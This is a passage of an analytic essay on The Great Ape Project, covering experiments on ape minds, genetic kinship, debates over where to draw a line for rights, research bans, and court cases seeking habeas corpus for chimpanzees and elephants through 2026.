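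An animal could manage this by following whichever clue made the stronger impression. A further experiment with 22 chimpanzees is harder to explain this way. The chimpanzees first chose a box because it rattled. The experimenter then revealed either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. In a visual version, they saw what looked like food through blurry glass, and the experimenter revealed either a clear screen or one with a picture of an apple glued to it. The stone and the picture removed the reason for the first choice without giving any evidence that food was in the other place. The chimpanzees switched significantly more often after seeing the stone or the picture than after seeing the leaf or the clear screen, and the effect was about the same for sight and sound. Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, told Scientific American, in *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence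 and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, that nobody on the team had thought the chimpanzees could do it.

The fourth experiment bears on Miles's question about what apes understand of other minds. A chimpanzee chose a location, then a competitor chose the opposite one. The chimpanzee could see whether the competitor had received evidence, but not always what the evidence was. The 22 chimpanzees changed their minds more often when they had no evidence and the competitor had strong evidence than when the reverse was true. This suggests that they keep track of who is in a position to know. The result is statistically much weaker than those of the other experiments (p = 0.043, just under the usual limit of 0.05). A chimpanzee could also succeed by learning to trust companions who have looked, without any concept of belief.

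The claim that apes can pretend was among the more doubtful ones made in 1993. The Foutses describe a chimpanzee signing "peekaboo" to a teddy bear, and Miles says that Chantek offered his toys food and drink. Bastos and Krupenye (2026) tested the claim experimentally in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language-trained bonobo*. Kanzi had learned to communicate by pointing to symbols on a board. A researcher pretended to fill two transparent cups from an empty pitcher, pretended to pour one cup back, and asked Kanzi where the juice was. According to the newsletter Capybara Dispatch, he pointed to the correct cup 34 times out of 50. Guessing would produce a score at least that high less than 1% of the time.

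Kanzi might have believed the cup held real juice, so the researchers offered him a choice between real and pretend juice. He took the real juice 77.8 per cent of the time, as Live Science reports in *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*. In a third test, he located an imaginary grape in 68.9 per cent of trials.

The comparative psychologist Daniel Povinelli told Scientific American that Kanzi may simply have noticed which cup the researcher had not touched. Kanzi's choice of real juice over pretend juice does not rule this out, because he could tell them apart by looking. The tests also involved only Kanzi, who had a lifetime of human company and training and died in March 2025 at the age of 44. Mongabay reports in *A bonobo named Kanzi could play pretend challenging ideas about animal imaginations* (2026) that researchers hope to try similar tests on apes without language training. Until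 they do, the belief experiments are the more important addition to the 1993 case, because they involved many more animals and tested a part of reasoning that critics had considered uniquely human. They still don't show that chimpanzees reason as well as people do.

### Kinship and DNA

Humans and chimpanzees look like separate kinds of being partly because all the intermediate forms have died out. Richard Dawkins (1993), in *Gaps in the Mind*, asks readers to imagine standing on the coast of Somalia and holding their mother's hand, while she holds her own mother's hand, and so on westwards across Africa. At one yard per person, the line reaches the ancestor that humans share with chimpanzees in under 300 miles. This ancestor holds a second daughter with her other hand, and that daughter's descendants form a line back to the coast that ends in a living chimpanzee. No mother and daughter in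 either line would belong to different species.

Dawkins then asks what would happen if the intermediates were still alive. Some gulls have such living intermediates. In Britain the herring gull and the lesser black-backed gull are distinct species that do not interbreed, but a chain of populations around the North Pole connects them, and neighbours in the chain do interbreed. If a similar chain joined humans to chimpanzees, a law that gave full rights to every human and none to any ape would need a cut-off between creatures who could have children together. Lawmakers avoid this problem only because the intermediates happen to be extinct.

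This is a good argument against treating the species boundary as a deep moral fact. It cannot show that the animals at the two ends of the chain are alike, since small steps can add up to a large difference. Dawkins also points out that a similar but much longer chain connects humans to every other animal and plant, so if continuity alone gave apes rights, all of those would have rights too.

In his chapter, *The Third Chimpanzee* (1993), Jared Diamond tries to measure how far humans differ genetically from other apes. He relies on work by Charles Sibley and Jon Ahlquist, who mixed DNA from two species and measured how far the melting point of the mixture fell below that of pure DNA. A fall of one degree Celsius means a difference of roughly 1 per cent. By this method, humans differ from chimpanzees and bonobos in 1.6 per cent of their DNA, which is where the figure of 98.4 per cent shared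 DNA comes from. Gorillas differ from all three by 2.3 per cent, so chimpanzees are more closely related to humans than to gorillas.

Diamond concludes that chimpanzees belong in the human genus. Two species of gibbon differ genetically by 2.2 per cent, and two North American songbirds, the red-eyed and white-eyed vireos, by 2.9 per cent, yet zoologists put each pair in a single genus. If they applied the same standard to humans, they would have to merge *Homo* and *Pan*. *Homo* is the older name and takes priority, so the chimpanzee would become *Homo troglodytes*. Diamond acknowledges that traditional taxonomists classify by important traits as well as by genetic distance, and that they could keep humans in a separate genus because of the human large brain and upright posture.

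His own examples also show that a small genetic difference can produce a large difference in behaviour, so the 98.4 per cent of DNA that chimpanzees share with humans is a poor measure of how similar their minds are. Chimpanzees and bonobos differ by only 0.7 per cent in their DNA but have very different sexual and social lives. The 200 or so species of cichlid fish in Lake Victoria differ by about 0.4 per cent on average, yet some graze on algae while others eat the young of other fish.

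The figure of 98.4 per cent now needs a qualification. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, published nearly gapless genomes of the chimpanzee, bonobo, gorilla, two orang-utan species and the siamang, a kind of gibbon. Between 12.5 and 27.3 per cent of an ape's DNA did not line up one-to-one with another species'. Much of this DNA is repetitive, which can make it hard for software to align, and some has been duplicated, moved or lost during evolution. Melting-point comparisons largely miss such differences, so the new figures measure something else and should not be subtracted from 98.4. The family tree has held up well. Yoo and colleagues date the split between humans and chimpanzees to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, close to the six to eight million that Diamond reported.

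Several contributors doubted that such numbers should matter morally. Goodall saw no use in reclassifying apes as human, and thought the campaign's task hard enough "without the waving of red flags". Rachels held that genes matter only because they make possible the intelligent, social and emotional lives that apes and humans lead. If he is right, revising the percentage would not change what people owe chimpanzees. Dawkins made a similar point about octopuses, which are very distant relatives of ours. If they had evolved brains and feelings to rival ours, their ancestry would be no reason to disregard them.

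Kinship is still useful as evidence about ape minds. Humans and chimpanzees inherited their brains from a common ancestor that lived a few million years ago, so when they behave alike, similar feelings are a likely cause. If an octopus cared for an orphan as Spindle cared for Mel, there would be much more reason to doubt that its feelings were like ours.

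## Whether the great apes are the right place to draw the line

*The Great Ape Project* argues that species is a bad reason for denying rights, yet its Declaration assigns rights by species. Every chimpanzee gets all three rights, including newborns and chimpanzees with severe brain damage, while a dolphin gets none, however intelligent it is. In their epilogue, *The Great Ape Project – and Beyond*, Cavalieri and Singer ask whether they are in danger of "a new form of speciesism". They admit that rigid species boundaries are "otherwise questionable" and defend this one as a political strategy.

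### Freeing a whole species at once

The strategy rests on a comparison with slavery in ancient Greece and Rome. Aristotle called slaves "animated property", and Cavalieri and Singer think the phrase fits animals today. Some slaves worked in chain gangs and others lived on affectionate terms with their owners, but the master always decided how they were treated. Pampered dogs and factory-farmed pigs depend on their owners in the same way. Bans on particular cruelties, such as branding slaves on the face, left slavery intact, and rebellions did almost nothing to end it. Slaves gained freedom through manumission, in which a master gave up ownership. The editors think this suits animals because it does not require them to win their own freedom.

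The editors say that freeing slaves one by one, as masters usually did, never led to noteworthy social progress. They therefore propose collective manumission, the freeing of a whole species at once. Their precedent is Messenia, a region of Greece whose people the Spartans held as helots, or bonded farm labourers. In 369 BC, after defeating Sparta at Leuctra, the Theban general Epaminondas freed all the Messenian helots together. Exiles returned from around the Greek Mediterranean, and Sparta's social structure, which had depended on helot labour, changed.

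The freeing of the Messenians does suggest that freeing a group can change a society more than freeing individuals. But Epaminondas, who freed them, was an enemy commander who gained by weakening Sparta, and the Messenians could then run their own state. No army stands to gain by freeing gorillas, and gorillas could not run or defend a state.

Cavalieri and Singer acknowledge the second problem, and propose that an international body protect the ape territories and help regulate areas that apes share with people. Apes too used to human society to return to the wild would stay in it and have guardians. The editors point to Liberia, founded as a homeland for freed American slaves, as evidence that returning captives to Africa is feasible. The settlers soon discriminated against the people already living there. The editors call this a typically human problem, but humans would also draw the borders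 of an ape territory.

The editors start with apes because they think the division between humans and animals is easiest to challenge there. People usually defend human privilege by appealing to kinship or special abilities, and apes are close relatives with some of those abilities. Campaigners can therefore argue for apes by their opponents' own standards. Apes who have learned signs can also convey something of how they see the world, so the editors regard them as a vanguard for all other animals.

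### Other places for the line

In his chapter *Sentientism*, Richard Ryder (1993) proposes sentience, the capacity for conscious experiences such as pain, as the guide to morality. He thinks kinship is too narrow a basis for concern, since people love adopted children and a cat may nurse a young rabbit. Species boundaries are also less firm than people suppose, because lions and tigers can produce fertile hybrids. On this view, chimpanzees matter because they can suffer, and any other animal that can suffer matters too. This avoids the charge of speciesism, but it leaves open which rights each animal should have, since an animal may feel pain without having any idea of a future that death would take away.

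Heta and Matti Häyry offer an answer, with three grades of rights:

- Beings who are aware of themselves as individuals continuing through time have rights to life and liberty and a right not to be tortured.
- Beings who lack this awareness but find imprisonment distressing have the rights to liberty and against torture.
- Beings who can feel only physical pain have a right not to have it deliberately inflicted on them.

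The Häyrys reserve the right to life for the first group because only its members can suffer from the thought of no longer existing. Their scheme follows from the book's arguments about minds more closely than a list of species does, but it would be harder to apply because someone would have to find out what each kind of animal understands. A newborn ape or human might also not qualify for the right to life. A species rule avoids such tests, much as a minimum voting age avoids testing each citizen's judgement. This is a practical reason to have a simple line, but it doesn't explain why the line should go around the great apes.

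The legal scholar Gary Francione (1993) would also have preferred to draw the line at sentience. In *Personhood, Property and Legal Competence*, he gives a legal reason for beginning with apes. The law distinguishes legal persons, who can hold rights, from property, which cannot. Francione illustrates the consequences with the case of Kenneth LeVasseur, a research assistant at the University of Hawaii who released two laboratory dolphins into the ocean in 1977 because he believed captivity was putting them in great danger. After his conviction for theft, LeVasseur argued on appeal that he had acted to prevent a greater harm to "another". The court answered that "another" meant a person, which could include a corporation but not a dolphin. It also regarded the theft as at least as great an evil as the harm he was trying to prevent.

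Francione concludes that laws against "unnecessary" suffering cannot do much for animals. Judges weigh the animal's interest, which no legal right protects, against the owner's property right, and the owner almost always wins. He therefore argues that apes need to become legal persons. This would not radically change the legal idea of a person, because the law has long treated companies as persons and once denied that status to slaves.

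American courts strike down some legal classifications only if they are irrational. Francione accepted that people could reasonably disagree about including all sentient animals, but he thought the great apes' minds were so similar to ours that separating humans from chimpanzees was as irrational as classifying people by hair colour. He overstates his case, because a judge could accept everything the contributors say about ape minds and still think the ability to take on legal duties is a rational basis for the distinction, even if a bad one.

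By 2006 Francione had turned against the project. In a passage that Cavalieri quotes, he called it "ill-conceived" because it treats some animals as special for being like humans. He compared it to a human rights campaign that started with the cleverest people and hoped to reach the others later. Thomas White, who argues that dolphins are persons, has the milder worry that gains for apes may come at the expense of animals with very different evolutionary histories. The theorist Cary Wolfe supports the proposal in practice but thinks it reinforces the old idea of a rights-holder, which is modeled on humans.

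Cavalieri replies to Wolfe that the contributors borrowed this picture deliberately, to show that people who tie rights to certain mental abilities apply that standard inconsistently. She replies to Francione that reforms often proceed in stages, as when special schools took mildly disabled children first and profoundly disabled ones later. Steve Sapontzis, who shares much of Francione's objection, also defends imperfect campaigns that build on people's existing sympathies. He argues that activists who reject every compromise may keep their consciences clean while animals go on suffering. But he also warns against losing sight of the ideal, because opponents can adopt the language of rights without changing what they do. He says some researchers already agree that laboratory animals have rights but maintain that killing them humanely respects those rights.

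Frans de Waal fears that success for apes would remove the barrier against other animals altogether, whereas Francione fears it would strengthen that barrier. De Waal wrote in 1996 that once apes have equal status on what he considered questionable grounds, "there is no way to keep out cockroaches". This is an exaggeration, because nobody has shown that cockroaches have emotional lives like those of apes. But he is right that the argument does not stop at the great apes, since any minimum level of mind that includes orang-utans may well include elephants and dolphins. Ryder and Sapontzis would welcome that result.

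### Research bans and resolutions

Neither prediction has been fully tested, because no country has given the great apes the three rights. Governments have mostly restricted research instead. In 1997 the British Home Secretary announced an end to licences for research on great apes, saying that the apes' "cognitive and behavioural characteristics and qualities" made it unethical to treat them as expendable. Cavalieri lists bans or moratoriums in New Zealand from 1999, the Netherlands from 2002, Sweden from 2003, Austria and Japan from 2006, Ireland from 2007 and Belgium from 2008. A nearly complete ban took effect across the European Union on 1 January 2013. Unlike the Declaration's ban on torture, it allows exceptions, such as research during an unexpected outbreak of a life-threatening human disease.

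For a chimpanzee who would otherwise have spent years in a laboratory, a research ban may matter as much as a right would. But a ban restricts only researchers. Britain stopped licensing ape research in 1997, but this did not protect Johnny, a chimpanzee who died outside his zoo enclosure in 2007. An ape also has no standing to object if a government lifts the ban.

These measures came after the book, but the book may not have caused them. The British minister's reasoning resembles the contributors', though politicians could also have learned about ape minds from Jane Goodall's earlier books or from television. Research on apes can also end for scientific reasons. In the United States, a bill to prohibit it was introduced in Congress in 2011 but did not become law. Later that year, a committee of the Institute of Medicine concluded that most biomedical research on chimpanzees was unnecessary.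 The National Institutes of Health then scaled down its chimpanzee research, and in 2015 it announced that it would retire its remaining research chimpanzees.

The link with the project is clearest in Spain. In 2007 the parliament of the Balearic Islands approved a resolution to grant legal rights to great apes. In 2008 the environmental committee of the Spanish parliament approved another, urging the country to embrace the ideals of the Great Ape Project. That wording is good evidence that the project influenced the committee. The resolution did not become law, and Spain still had no law on great apes in 2023, when its animal welfare act instructed the government to present a bill on them.

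### Chimpanzees in court

The philosopher Bernard Rollin (1993) expected the courts to move faster than legislatures. In *The Ascent of Apes*, he imagined a trial on behalf of an ape whose owners had handed it over to a laboratory. The ape had already learned to sign, so it could tell its own story. Rollin thought the animals would benefit whatever the verdict, because the publicity would expose how little the law protected them.

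In 2007 the Austrian campaigner Martin Balluch asked a court to appoint him guardian of Matthew Hiasl Pan, a sanctuary chimpanzee who had been promised money by a benefactor. Balluch hoped eventually to have the chimpanzee declared a legal person, but Austrian courts up to the Supreme Court rejected the application. In December 2013 Steven Wise's organisation, the Nonhuman Rights Project, asked a New York court for a writ of habeas corpus, an order that makes a jailer justify holding a prisoner, on behalf of Tommy, a chimpanzee kept on a used-trailer lot. An appeal court refused in 2014, reasoning that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties.

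In 2018 New York's highest court declined to hear a further appeal for Tommy and another chimpanzee, Kiko. Judge Eugene Fahey agreed with the outcome but wrote separately that a chimpanzee is not merely a thing. The court ruled against an elephant called Happy in 2022, after Fahey had left.

By then, a judge in Argentina had gone much further. In November 2016 María Alejandra Mauricio granted habeas corpus to Cecilia, a chimpanzee who lived alone in the Mendoza zoo. She recognised Cecilia as a nonhuman legal person and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil affiliated with the Great Ape Project. The ruling shows that a court can treat an ape as a legal person, but it freed only one chimpanzee, so it was closer to freeing a single slave than to freeing a species.

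A ruling on one animal can affect many others if it sets a precedent, and a Michigan case set one against chimpanzees. In 2023 the Nonhuman Rights Project sought the release of seven chimpanzees from the DeYoung Family Zoo to a sanctuary. The state's Court of Appeals ruled in October 2025 that chimpanzees are not persons who can seek habeas corpus. The judges added that an exception for intelligent animals "has no natural stopping point", CBS News reported. They reached the same conclusion as de Waal about the line, and they also relied on the argument that chimpanzees cannot exchange some of their freedom for the protection of the law.

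Singer joined the case in February 2026, when Comstock, Singer and Lerner (2026), in *Motion for Leave to File Late Amicus Brief*, asked the Michigan Supreme Court to accept a brief on the link between rights and duties. Earlier judges had said that people who cannot bear duties still have rights because humans can bear duties collectively. The three philosophers reply that Americans collectively elect their president, but it does not follow that American children may vote. They also imagine that scientists have enhanced a chimpanzee's brain until the animal has every human ability. They argue that it would be absurd to deny rights to this chimpanzee just because ordinary chimpanzees lack those abilities.

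The brief concludes that an individual's treatment should depend on its own characteristics, "not the characteristics of their relatives". This is a good answer to the judges, but it is hard to reconcile with the 1993 strategy, which gives a brain-damaged gorilla the same rights as other gorillas because of its species. The brief argues that, instead of considering species, a court should ask whether the chimpanzees have an interest in bodily liberty that habeas corpus would protect, and what burden recognising it would place on society. It requests only a hearing on whether the captivity is lawful, which would not guarantee release. Its test gives judges a principle for deciding later cases, but it would also cover any other animal with a similar interest, so it does not draw the line at the great apes.

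On 17 July 2026, the Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC*. The majority said only that they were not persuaded to review the questions. This left the lower court's ruling in force without endorsing its reasoning. Justice Elizabeth Welch dissented. She cited the philosophers' brief by name and agreed that a test based on duties would exclude people too young or too ill to make decisions for themselves. Her dissent is direct evidence that Singer's arguments influenced a judge, although they reached her through a new brief rather than the 1993 book.

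Welch's opinion also comes close to what Rollin had imagined. She retells the story of Bruno, a chimpanzee in a biomedical facility who had learned American Sign Language. When a researcher asked for his name, Bruno signed "key out". The anecdote has the weaknesses of other translated ape conversations, but Bruno repeated the signs and crouched by the cage door, which makes the researcher's interpretation plausible. Welch treats chimpanzees' personhood as an open question. She wants the court to examine whether new knowledge about them should change the law, and notes that the legislature could also act.

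On 6 August the Nonhuman Rights Project filed *Plaintiff-Appellant's Motion for Reconsideration* (2026) with the court. In January 2026 a Hawaiian appeal court had already relied on the Michigan ruling when it held that Mari and Vaigai, two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo, were not persons for habeas corpus. Opponents of a similar claim for elephants in Pittsburgh had cited it too. The editors had hoped that a victory for apes would open the way for other species, but a defeat for apes can also become a precedent against other species.

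Campaigners took up other animals' cases without waiting for apes to win. Hawaii's Supreme Court agreed in June to hear the elephants' case. *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* (Fahey, 2026) supported the elephants in October, and the court had not yet ruled when *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity* (Angarone, 2026) reported on the case in November. A victory for the elephants would be evidence against Francione's fear that ape campaigns keep other species out, although it would not prove that the ape cases had helped.

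### From great apes to all primates

The Great Ape Project now names bonobos separately in its own declaration but still covers only the great apes. Other campaigners want to include all primates, including monkeys and lemurs. In *Fundamental rights for primates*, Fasel, Blattner and Mannino (2016) proposed rights to life and to physical and mental integrity for all primates. In February 2022, voters in the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt rejected an initiative to put these rights into the cantonal constitution by about three to one.

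Primate researchers and others have since written a sixteen-article Universal Declaration of the Rights of Nonhuman Primates. Its sign-up page, *Sign the Universal Declaration of the Rights of Nonhuman Primates*, credits 282 authors from 62 countries, more than eight times as many authors as the 1993 book had. They describe primates as conscious, sentient beings with interests, cultures and dignity of their own. In 2026 the text was under review at the *International Journal of Primatology*. It has no legal force, and its signatories speak for themselves rather than their institutions. The number of authors shows that rights for other primates have support well beyond the philosophers who promoted the idea in 1993. But the declaration still draws the line by biological group, so it includes every lemur and excludes every elephant, whatever their minds are like.
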